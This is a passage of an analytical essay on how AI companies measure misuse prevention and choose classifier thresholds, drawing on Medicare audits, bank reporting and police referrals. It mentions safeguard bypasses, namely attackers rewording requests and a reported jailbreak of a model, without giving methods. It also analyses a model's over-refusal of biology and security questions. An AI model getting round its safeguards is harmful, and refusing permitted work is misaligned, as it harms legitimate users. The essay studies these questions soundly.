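Suppose that a company bans 100,000 accounts for running scams. To find out how many scammers it stopped, it would have to make several deductions:

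| Deduction | What remains |
|---|---|
| 5,000 bans were mistakes | 95,000 accounts |
| Many scammers had several accounts | 30,000 people |
| 20,000 people return under new accounts | 10,000 people |
| 6,000 people switch to another company's model | 4,000 people |
| For 3,000 people, the model was already refusing to help | 1,000 people |

The ban count would then be 100 times the number of scammers who lost useful help from AI. The smaller number slightly understates what the bans achieve, because a scammer who has to open a new account every week loses time. A full estimate would also include people who never tried to use the service for a scam because they expected a ban.

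Ineffective bans can raise the number of bans a company records. If a banned scammer comes back ten times and the company catches him each time, it records 11 bans. If it had kept him out after the first, it would have recorded only one. A company that linked accounts through payment details or devices could estimate how many of its bans were of people it had already banned.

A count of blocked requests can overstate how much misuse screening prevents. An attacker may reword a request 20 times and get an answer on the 21st attempt. The company would record 20 blocks and one miss, as if it had stopped more than 95% of the misuse, although the attacker got the answer. To measure prevention, the company should count attackers who gave up without a useful answer.

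Case studies give more detail about what a company stopped, but companies choose which ones to publish. Anthropic's cases show that its investigators can find serious operations, but not what share of them they find. Case studies can also describe harm that nobody prevented, such as the theft of identity records in the espionage case. Anthropic can take credit for preventing what the attackers would have done next, but any account of that is a guess, as it is for the expelled clinic's future billing.

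AI companies can determine part of what would have happened without screening better than Medicare can, because CMS cannot rerun a year without its Fraud Prevention System. If a company has kept a blocked request, it can rerun the request privately with the classifier turned off and ask experts to judge the answer. If the model refuses or gives useless instructions, the block prevented little. The company can also check whether an older model or an ordinary web search provides the same information.

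### Why prevented harm has no price

Suppose a classifier blocks a question about making a pathogen more dangerous, and experts agree that the answer would have been useful. The value of the block still depends on who asked and what they would have done next. Perhaps between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 people who ask such questions want to hurt someone. For those who do, the chance that the answer would make the difference between a failed attack and a successful one may be between one in ten and one in 1,000.

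If a successful attack would do $1 billion of damage, the block is worth $100,000 at the high end of both ranges and $10 at the low end. A company could defend almost any figure in between. The estimate also assumes that the damage from an attack is known, although a pathogen might infect ten people or millions.

When CMS withholds a Medicare payment, it knows the exact amount, even if it is unsure how much it will save on future claims. Different kinds of Medicare fraud all cost the programme money, so CMS can add the amount withheld on a false catheter claim to the amount withheld on a false physiotherapy claim. To produce a similar total, an AI company would have to decide how many blocked romance scams equal one blocked cyberattack.

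CMS could also correct its estimates using adjustment factors based on historical data, including how much money each contractor's earlier cases had brought in. AI companies might do something similar for common crimes such as scams, by asking victims or banks whether losses fell after a group of bans. They would have no such history for biological attacks. If no attack happens, a company can't tell whether its classifier stopped one or nobody was planning one.

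## How a threshold should be chosen

An AI company may not know how much harm a missed case of misuse does, but it still has to decide how suspicious a request must be before its system acts. Any threshold it picks implies how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one miss.

### The cost rule

Suppose a request has probability p of being misuse. Call the cost of a false alarm C_F and the cost of a miss C_M.

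1. If the company acts on the request, it makes a mistake only if the request is legitimate. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_F.
2. If the company lets the request through, it makes a mistake only if the request is misuse. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_M.
3. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_F is less than p × C_M, which rearranges to p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If a false alarm and a miss do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. In an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a false alarm does four times as much harm as a miss, so the threshold is 80%.

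If a miss does 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,000, or 0.1%. The company should then act on a request that has one chance in 500 of being misuse, even though it will be wrong about 499 of every 500 such requests. Low precision can therefore be a deliberate choice. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) gives the example of a bank, which may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

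The rule applies to each request, not to the average across all flagged requests. Suppose one miss is as bad as 999 false alarms, so the threshold is a 0.1% probability of misuse. If a detector flags 10,000 requests and 100 of them are misuse, its overall precision is 1%, ten times the threshold. But if the 5,000 least suspicious flags include only one case of misuse, they produce 4,999 false alarms to avoid one miss, far more than the 999 that would be justified. A company can check whether its threshold is too low by examining the flags just above it.

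Doctors use the same arithmetic in reverse to work out how bad a patient considers one error compared with the other. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are 1 to 4, so he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A 5% threshold would mean he considered it 19 times as bad (*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*). Anyone who knew the probability of misuse at which an AI company blocks a request could calculate in the same way how bad the company considers missed misuse compared with blocking a legitimate request.

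### Calibrated scores and known costs

The rule works only if the detector's score is a calibrated probability, which means about 2% of the requests scored at 2% are misuse. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that someone who has only a calibrated score can do no better than to treat it as the true probability. Many detectors' scores only rank requests from least to most suspicious, and *To do or not to do* (2021) warns that such scores are not enough.

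A detector can also be calibrated on test data and badly wrong in use. Suppose engineers calibrate one on data in which half the requests are misuse, and it gives a request a score of 90%. The evidence has raised the odds of misuse from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, multiplying them by nine. On a service where one request in 10,000 is misuse, the same evidence raises the odds from 1 to 9,999 to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. That is below even a threshold of 0.1%, so the company should let the request through.

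The company can correct for this if it knows the base rate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that the operator of a calibrated detector knows how to move the threshold when the base rate or the costs change. Here the company should flag scores above about 91%. If it applied the 0.1% threshold to the raw scores, it would flag nearly everything.

Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of reading, just as measuring misses does. The company can instead try every possible threshold on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total loss from misses and false alarms. This doesn't require calibrated scores, but the company must still correct for the share of misuse in the data.

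The other condition is that the company knows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If it knows only that a miss is between 100 and 10,000 times as bad, the threshold could be anywhere from 1% to 0.01%.

C_M should also include only the harm that the action would prevent. If a fallback sends a scammer's request to an older model that writes the same scam just as well, the fallback prevents no harm, so missing that request causes no extra harm.

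### The weights behind Gemini's probes

Google DeepMind has published the rule it used to choose thresholds for its cyberattack detectors. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data, which are examples kept apart for this purpose. They gave these weights to the three kinds of error:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary prompts | 50 |
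| Missed attacks | 5 |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 2 |

They explain that they almost never want to flag an ordinary prompt, while an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable. The weights apply to rates, so giving false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks does not mean that one such false alarm is ten times as bad as one missed attack. There are far more ordinary prompts than attacks, so one percentage point of false alarms affects many more people than one percentage point of misses.

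To convert the weights into costs per case, take one dataset of ordinary prompts and one of attacks, and let b be the base rate of attacks in real use. If f is the false alarm rate and m is the share of attacks missed, the expected cost per request is:

(1 − b) × f × C_F + b × m × C_M

The researchers minimised 50f + 5m. For the two formulas to favour the same threshold, (1 − b) × C_F must be to b × C_M as 50 is to 5. Therefore:

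C_M / C_F = (5/50) × (1 − b)/b

If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the weights make a missed attack about 1,000 times (0.1 × 9,999) as bad as a false alarm. Under these weights, the detector should flag any request with more than roughly a 0.1% probability of being an attack.

In an earlier version of the work, the researchers gave misses a weight of 1. This produced fewer false alarms but very many misses, so they raised it to 5. What either weight implies depends on the base rate:

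| Base rate of attacks | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms, at a weight of 5 | At a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

For the probe that the researchers selected, the heavier weight cut the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. In a million requests with 100 attacks, it would catch about eight more attacks and raise roughly 4,900 more false alarms, or about 600 for each additional attack caught. The heavier weight is therefore better only if missing an attack does more harm than about 600 false alarms.

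The weight of 2 had no effect on the threshold, because the validation data included no legitimate security questions. It affects only the overall score that the researchers used to compare detectors. Even with this low weight, a false alarm on a security question counts for less than one on an ordinary prompt only if security questions make up more than about 4% of legitimate prompts. If they make up 2%, it counts about twice as much, since 2 divided by 2% is 100 and 50 divided by 98% is about 51.

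Kramár and colleagues do not say that they derived the weights from estimated costs. They changed one weight after seeing the results, which suggests that they partly worked backwards from acceptable error rates. This is reasonable when nobody knows the costs, but they should still calculate the ratio that the weights imply, because a ratio of 1,000 to 1 is easier to question than a weight of 5.

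### When capacity sets the threshold

Human investigators can handle only a limited number of cases. A safety team with time for 200 accounts a week can rank all accounts by suspicion score and investigate the top 200. The threshold is then the 200th account's score.

This method needs only a ranking, not calibrated probabilities, but it ignores the costs of mistakes. Suppose a review takes $20 of staff time, and exposing a scammer's account prevents $10,000 of losses. A review is worth doing whenever the account has more than a 0.2% chance of belonging to a scammer. If the 200th account has a 30% chance, the next one on the list probably has nearly the same, and reviewing it would prevent about $3,000 of losses on average for $20, so the company should hire more reviewers. If the 200th account has a 0.05% chance, reviews at the bottom of the list cost more than they save.

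A capacity threshold also moves when the amount of misuse changes. If 500 new scam accounts appear in one week, they fill the whole list, and the team no longer reaches accounts it would have investigated a week earlier. A fixed threshold would produce a backlog, so managers would at least see that something had changed.

Ranking cases by probability alone can put the wrong ones first. Suppose CMS is 80% sure that one clinic has billed Medicare for $20,000 of false claims, and 10% sure that a new supplier has billed for $5 million. The expected loss is $16,000 in the first case and $500,000 in the second, so investigators should start with the supplier. An AI company can do the same with rough grades of severity, even if it can't estimate the harm in dollars for each case.

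Computing capacity is also limited, so the researchers can widen or narrow the band of uncertain prompts that the Gemini cascade sends to the language model, depending on how much computing they want to use. To find the best band for each amount of computing, they first send every prompt to the language model. They then switch prompts to the probe, starting with those where the switch adds the least error per language-model call saved.

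### Separate thresholds for separate actions

A company that can respond in several ways needs a threshold for each response. Suppose again that a scammer's account would do $10,000 of harm. Moving an account to a weaker model would cost an honest customer $50 and prevent half of a scammer's harm. Closing it would cost an honest customer $5,000 and prevent all of a scammer's harm.

Using the weaker model is better than doing nothing when the probability of misuse is above 50/(50 + 5,000), or about 1%. Closing the account is better than doing nothing above 5,000/(5,000 + 10,000), or 33%. But closing the account is better than using the weaker model only above about 50%, because it costs an honest customer another $4,950 and prevents another $5,000 of harm. A severe response therefore needs more evidence when a milder one is available.

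Closer review can have the lowest threshold because an honest user may never notice it, though it takes staff time and may intrude on the user's privacy. Reviews are also slow, so a company might switch the account to a weaker model to limit the harm until someone has looked at it.

Costs vary by subject as well as by response. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories:

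| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power supply | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
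| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Defenders regularly use some of the techniques in the first category. Anthropic blocks these techniques anyway because it thinks they help attackers much more than they help defenders. In the cost rule, this corresponds to a high C_M and a comparatively low C_F.

### How Anthropic tuned Fable 5

In 2025, Anthropic was trying to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it blocked almost all biology. Anthropic said it no longer trusted a narrow filter because it was worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with dangerous biological research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, its Mythos-class models, which include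 Fable 5, were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

The safeguards affected less than 5% of sessions on average, but they were much stricter in particular subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI found the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

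*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published as the model returned from a suspension in June, explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It also added a cybersecurity classifier that blocks a newly reported way around the safeguards more than 99% of the time, but flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

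The cost rule gives little support to that last change. The method had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Blocking it on Fable 5 therefore prevented little harm directly, though the classifier may also stop related requests that weaker models can't answer.

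In August Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards, and it reported that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the overblocking had become a running joke and described the update as "a rewrite, not a removal." Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now get through far more often. Fable 5 still falls back to Opus 5 for virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

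### Three ways to get fewer flags

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 biology questions a day, of which 50 are dangerous. The company could cut the number to 150 in three ways:

- It could raise the threshold. The classifier would be no better at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones, so it might now catch only 40 of the 50.
- It could improve the classifier, which might then catch all 50 with 850 fewer false alarms.
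- It could narrow its definition of a dangerous question. If it decided that 850 of the flagged questions no longer belonged to a restricted topic, the classifier would stop flagging them. Even if five of those were in fact dangerous, the company would not count them as misses.

All three produce 85% fewer flags, so that figure alone can't show which of them a company has done.

Anthropic's August update was mainly a mixture of the second and third. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should restrict, describing harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier, which still covered harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic also says the boundary between allowed and blocked content moved, leaving a smaller safety margin than at launch, but this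 came from the new rules and classifier rather than from a higher threshold on the old one.

The improvement for biology users may have come partly from missing more of the research the classifier is meant to catch. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't report recall for either version, so readers can't tell whether, or by how much, recall fell.

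The 85% may also show how imprecise the first classifier was, depending on what it measures. If it is the fall in all fallbacks, and the new classifier still catches everything it should, then at most 15 of every 100 earlier fallbacks involved restricted content. That would put the old classifier's precision at 15% or less, even counting every dual-use question as a correct flag. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the 85% as a fall in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If that is what the company measured, the 15% limit doesn't follow, because the figure doesn't cover the other fallbacks.

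Anthropic changed the definition more openly when it released Fable 5.1 in September. It expected about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, partly because it now allowed people to use the model to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them. Flags on requests to find flaws had been correct under the old rules, so their removal reflects a change of policy, and only the rest of the reduction can show that the classifier makes fewer mistakes. Anthropic said the safeguards on Fable 5.1 were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5 because the newer model was better at cyberattacks.

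### Can a catastrophe justify any number of false alarms?

Anthropic defended the broad biology block by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic. Taken to its limit, this argument seems to justify any number of false alarms. Suppose a successful attack would do $1 billion of damage, and one answer would raise an attacker's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Missing that attacker's request then has an expected cost of $1 million. If a fallback costs an honest user $1, the company should use it whenever there is more than about one chance in a million that the user is an attacker.

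For a pandemic that did $10 trillion of damage, the threshold would fall to one in 10 billion. The company would have to block a question even if it expected fewer than one person on Earth to misuse the answer. It might have to block questions about cooking, since nobody could prove that they carry a lower risk.

Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of one attack in a million requests takes a sample of about three million requests with no attacks among them, and no test could rule out a rate of one in 10 billion. The threshold would then depend almost entirely on a guess. Even Anthropic judges how dangerous its models are partly by informal means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has reached a higher level of risk, although he thinks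 most of these decisions are good. He asks Anthropic to say what test result would have put the latest model in the next category for biology.

Defenders of a broad block can answer that the true probability may be higher than the guess as well as lower, and a company that guesses too low can't undo a pandemic. If it blocks too much, it can tell from user complaints and from the harmless requests in its logs, and it can narrow the classifier within weeks, as Anthropic did. A missed attacker may leave no sign until it is too late. Starting with a broad block and narrowing it later is therefore safer than starting narrow and broadening it, provided that the company does narrow it.

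Another objection is that people can move to less guarded models. Attackers still get help there, and honest users may end up on a service with no monitoring. Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning in its draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The scale measures harm relative to what attackers can already do with other tools. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that let a model discover the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects that flaw.

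For biology, however, Anthropic says its tests found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is right, switching to another model would not help the attacker, and the block prevents harm for as long as Fable 5 keeps its lead. This argument applies only to those capabilities, so it does not justify blocking questions that any textbook answers.

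When people have to review the flags, lowering the threshold can reduce the amount of misuse they find, because their attention is limited. Suppose reviewers can read 1,000 flags a week. At a high threshold, the detector raises 1,000 flags, including 50 cases of misuse, and the reviewers find all 50. At a lower threshold, it raises 20,000 flags, including 60 cases. If the reviewers pick 1,000 of those flags at random, they will find only about three cases. The recall of the whole system is then much lower, even though the detector's own recall has improved.

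Reviewers who start with the highest scores avoid most of this loss, and an automatic fallback avoids all of it because nobody has to read the flag. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to send every slight suspicion to a safety team, but it has little force against the way Anthropic blocks biology on Fable 5.

A safety margin also makes the system harder to defeat, which a count of caught requests doesn't measure. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the classifier's boundary. With a wide margin, an attacker who does this reaches content that is probably harmless, and needs a much better jailbreak to reach anything dangerous. Some false alarms therefore help protect the system even when no attacker sent the flagged requests.

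The argument fails because it leaves out the harm that false alarms do. Delaying a student's homework may do only about a dollar of harm, but Anthropic thinks that AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine, and says that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its own drug design work about tenfold. If blocked requests caused a one-month delay to a drug that saves 1,200 lives a year, about 100 people would die who could have been saved. Missed misuse and false alarms can then both do great harm, so the size of a possible catastrophe is not enough to determine the threshold.

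Many false alarms are therefore easiest to justify where the model adds something that an attacker can't get elsewhere and the response is mild. A fallback for advanced virology is easier to justify than a block on school biology, and the same low probability of misuse doesn't justify closing a virologist's account. Anthropic's August update fits this pattern for everyday questions. For professional research, false alarms and missed misuse both remain very harmful, so any threshold will do serious harm to someone.

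Knowing more about the user can help there, because it changes the probability of misuse rather than the threshold. Anthropic still keeps strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.2, but *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company has expanded the programmes through which vetted organisations can use the less restricted Mythos. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, and it offers selected institutions a less restricted version. If the chance that a virology question comes from an attacker is one in 10,000 for a stranger and one in a million for a vetted laboratory, a company with a threshold of one in 100,000 can block the stranger's question and answer the laboratory's.

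## Who gains and who loses from a threshold

The cost rule gives a sensible threshold only if whoever applies it counts everyone's losses. An AI company pays for its own staff, computers and lawyers, but when it wrongly blocks a biologist, the biologist suffers most of the harm, and when it misses a scam, the victim does. A company that counts only its own expenses will therefore underestimate the harm from both errors. Its threshold could end up too low or too high, depending on which error's harm it underestimates more.

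### Whose costs count

Suppose a false alarm does $50 of harm in total and a missed case of misuse does $100,000. The company itself loses only $1 from a false alarm, because few users leave over one blocked request. What it loses from a miss depends on whether anyone traces the harm back to its model:

| Costs counted | False alarm | Miss | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $50 | $100,000 | 0.05% |
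| The company's, if the miss makes the news | $1 | $20,000 | 0.005% |
| The company's, if nobody traces the miss | $1 | $10 | 9% |

In the middle row, the company blocks requests that have one chance in 10,000 of being misuse. Blocking 10,000 such requests does about $500,000 of harm and prevents about $100,000 of harm. In the bottom row, the company answers a request that has one chance in 20 of being misuse. It accepts $5,000 of expected harm to other people in order to avoid a $50 false alarm.

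The same company could therefore be too strict about biological weapons and too lax about romance scams. Investigators would probably try to find out which model had helped with a biological attack, but hardly anyone traces a romance scam to a model.

### A miss that made the news

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. Staff reviewed the account and closed it, but did not tell the police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) made the earlier ban widely known. Canadian ministers called the company to a meeting, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. DW reported that the province's premier called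 the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient."

The detector had worked, and the dispute is about the threshold for calling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning." Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees looked at the activity and some wanted to contact the police.

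The reviewers had to decide without knowing which account's owner would attack, although after an attack people naturally judge the decision by that one account. If 1,000 accounts looked equally alarming and one of their owners went on to kill, a rule that sent police to the killer would also have sent them to 999 people who were not going to attack anyone. Those visits may well be worth making to save eight lives, but any assessment of the rule should count them.

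According to Edelson, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. The point is reasonable but hard to make after a shooting, because nobody can name the people who were spared a visit.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referral. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for a case to qualify, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it closed in June 2025. She also wrote that work on the criteria began several months before her letter, so the public reaction to the shooting can't explain the whole change.

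OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to charges. Readers can't tell whether the new criteria raised the number of referrals or how many referrals concerned people who were no danger.

OpenAI said the referrals were disrupting violent plots, and it linked to news reports of two cases. In one, a Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but if it was a mistake, an innocent man lost almost two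 months of freedom, and that loss doesn't appear in OpenAI's accounts.

### Crying wolf

Banks face a similar choice when they look for money laundering. They monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to a government agency, which uses the reports to decide whom to investigate. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when the government fines banks for laundering they fail to report. A fine gives banks a reason to report, but an excessive fine makes them report transactions that are barely suspicious, and the agency then learns less from each report.

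A simplified example shows how. A bank has 100 transactions with a 30% chance of being laundering, 900 with a 2% chance and 9,000 with a 0.1% chance. Each report costs the bank $100 to prepare, and every case that it fails to report eventually comes to light. The bank will report a transaction if the chance of laundering multiplied by the fine is more than $100. The agency has time for 100 investigations and can't tell strong reports from weak ones:

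| Fine per missed case | Reports | Laundering cases among them | Cases the agency can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 48 | 5 |
| $200,000 | 10,000 | 57 | Fewer than 1 |

If the bank faces the largest fine, it reports everything, and the agency learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing. Since the bank would have no reason to report without a fine, the best fine is somewhere between zero and the largest.

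Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks doesn't always have this effect. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reporting before and after inspections and found that inspections led banks to file more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is consistent with Takáts, whose warning is about excessive fines. An inspection can also teach a bank to monitor better, and a bank that had been reporting too little could file many more reports without lowering their quality.

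The model only partly fits AI companies because it assumes a fine for failing to report. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) explains that American and Canadian law allows companies to disclose personal information to the authorities in an emergency but does not require it. Lawsuits, angry ministers and bad publicity can still penalize a company for failing to report, but nobody sets the size of these penalties in advance, and they fall almost entirely on misses that end in a visible disaster.

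The example also assumes that the agency can't rank the reports. An AI company can send the conversation and say how serious its reviewers think the case is, so the police can start with the worst ones. That works only if the company sends enough context, and the Brazilian farmer's lawyer disputes that it did. About 200 referrals in three months, spread over an unknown number of police forces, also don't seem like enough to overwhelm them. The danger of overwhelming the police would grow if a law imposed large fines for every missed threat, or if companies began to refer cases automatically.

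The dilution argument leaves out the harm to people who are reported. A weak bank report may only waste an investigator's time, but a weak report about violence may bring armed police to someone's home. Too many police referrals can therefore do harm even if the police have time to investigate them all.

### Auditors who keep a share

A reward can lead to excessive flagging as easily as a fine can. Medicare's recovery audit contractors, the firms whose hospital audits Shi studied, keep a percentage of what they recover. They look for improper payments, whether or not anyone has cheated. Their duties, set out in CMS's *Statement of Work (SOW)* (2025), also include finding underpayments, where Medicare owes the health care provider money.

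Congress chose this way of paying recovery auditors. They receive their percentage and no other administrative funding, while Medicare's other administrative contractors had traditionally received a fixed annual budget, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). Critics said this encouraged the auditors to deny claims aggressively.

In the trial before the national programme, the firms could keep their fee even if the provider later won an appeal, as GAO's *Medicare Recovery Audit Contracting* describes. CMS changed this for the national programme, requiring a firm to refund its fee if it loses at any level of appeal.

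A firm can still profit from weak denials if it has to refund its fee when a hospital wins an appeal. Suppose the fee is 10%, a hospital stay costs $10,000, and reviewing it costs the firm $200. Under the trial's rules, denying the claim earned the firm a $1,000 fee and an $800 profit, however weak its reasons were. Suppose also that hospitals appeal 30% of weak denials and win 70% of those appeals. With the refund rule, the firm would return its fee in 21% of cases and still make an average profit of $590. Even if hospitals appealed every time, it would make $100. It would lose money on weak denials only if hospitals got more than 80% of them overturned.

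A refund takes back what the audit firm earned from a mistake, but the firm doesn't pay for the harm, and the hospital still has to cover its own costs. In 2016, 43% of hospitals reported spending more than $10,000 on managing the audits, and another 24% reported spending more than $25,000, according to RevCycleIntelligence.

Providers still appealed 500,629 claims in fiscal year 2013, or 30.7% of the findings that Medicare had overpaid, according to JD Supra's *CMS Issues 2013 RAC Report to Congress*. Over 94% of the overpayments involved inpatient hospital stays, many of them short. The appeals added to a backlog at the office that hears third-level appeals, where the wait was two years, according to HealthExec's *RAC report to Congress disputes accusations of poor accuracy*. The backlog was starting to affect some patients who had filed their own appeals, even though they had priority.

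The two sides could not agree on how often the auditors were wrong. The same programme produced overturn rates from 9% to 72%, depending on what people counted:

| Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 9% | Claims overturned in 2013 as a share of all overpayment decisions (calculated from CMS's figures) |
| 18.1% | CMS's own figure for 2013, in which one claim can count as several appeals |
| 30% | Claims overturned in 2013 as a share of claims first appealed that year (calculated from CMS's figures) |
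| 62% | Formal appeals that providers won, in the data RevCycleIntelligence reports |
| 72% | Hospitals' appeals against inpatient denials, a finding HealthExec attributes to OIG |

CMS preferred a low figure for the reversal rate on appeal, and hospitals preferred a high one. None of these rates measures the share of decisions that were wrong, and the same is true of reversal rates for appeals against AI bans. CMS argued that a reversal does not necessarily mean the auditor made a mistake.

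The auditors' reported successes may have been overstated. In a 2006 report on the trial, CMS said the firms had identified $303.5 million in improper payments. GAO notes that this figure left out the results of appeals that were still pending or were filed later. The early savings figures for the Fraud Prevention System had a similar omission.

CMS later added stronger penalties. LaPointe reported that in fiscal year 2018 CMS required the firms to keep an accuracy score of at least 95% and to stay within a limit on overturned decisions. If a firm failed either test, CMS reduced the number of claims it could review. This costs the firm more than a refund does, because it also loses the fees it would have earned on correct findings.

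The firms found about $89 million in overpayments that year, down from $3.65 billion in 2013, according to California Healthline's *RAC Program Recouped $3B for Medicare in FY 2013, Report Finds*. Most of the fall came before the accuracy rules, so they are unlikely to be the main cause. LaPointe's *Net Medicare Improper Payment Recoveries Dropped 91% in 2015* reports that CMS blamed the 2015 drop on delays in awarding contracts and limits on reviewing whether patients needed to be admitted.

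Some of the lost reviews would have been worthwhile. Shi found that the audits saved Medicare at least $24 for each dollar it spent on them, so a rule that made auditors too cautious would also cost Medicare money. Making auditors pay for wrong denials without discouraging correct ones is difficult.

### The Fable 5 suspension

No AI company earns a fee for each request it blocks, but a company can lose its whole market if a government decides it has blocked too few requests, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

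Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. The US government placed export controls on both models on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

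The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

Anthropic says the method gave access only to routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. The company has an interest in playing the problem down, but it named those models, so outsiders can test whether they can do the same work. It also says government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and found both versions extremely strong.

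If Anthropic is right, the suspension prevented little harm and took a useful tool away from defenders. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to protect computer systems. They lost access too, and the government did not approve its return to a first set of American organisations until 26 June. Any flaw they would have found and repaired in those two weeks went unrepaired for longer.

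The government had a case for acting quickly, because on 12 June it could not be sure the method was as limited as Anthropic later concluded, and nobody can take back a working attack once a model has written it. But the officials who issued the order were not harmed by the lost sales or delayed repairs, while they could expect blame if an attack followed. They were in much the same position as the company in the middle row of the first table.

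The suspension also changed the incentives of Anthropic's staff. One reported bypass had cost the company 19 days of sales on its newest model, while an extra false alarm costs it very little. Anthropic openly said that the new classifier causes more false alarms in ordinary coding. It reported how often the classifier stops the reported bypass method, but not how many more harmless requests it blocks. The government had asked about the bypass, and programmers had no comparable power to ask about the false alarms.

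Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be before a government should act. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that grades a bypass by what it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. With such a scale, a government could respond more mildly to a minor bypass. But the companies drafting it sell AI models or host them for customers, so a government would be wise to check their scores.

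### Pressure from customers and rivals

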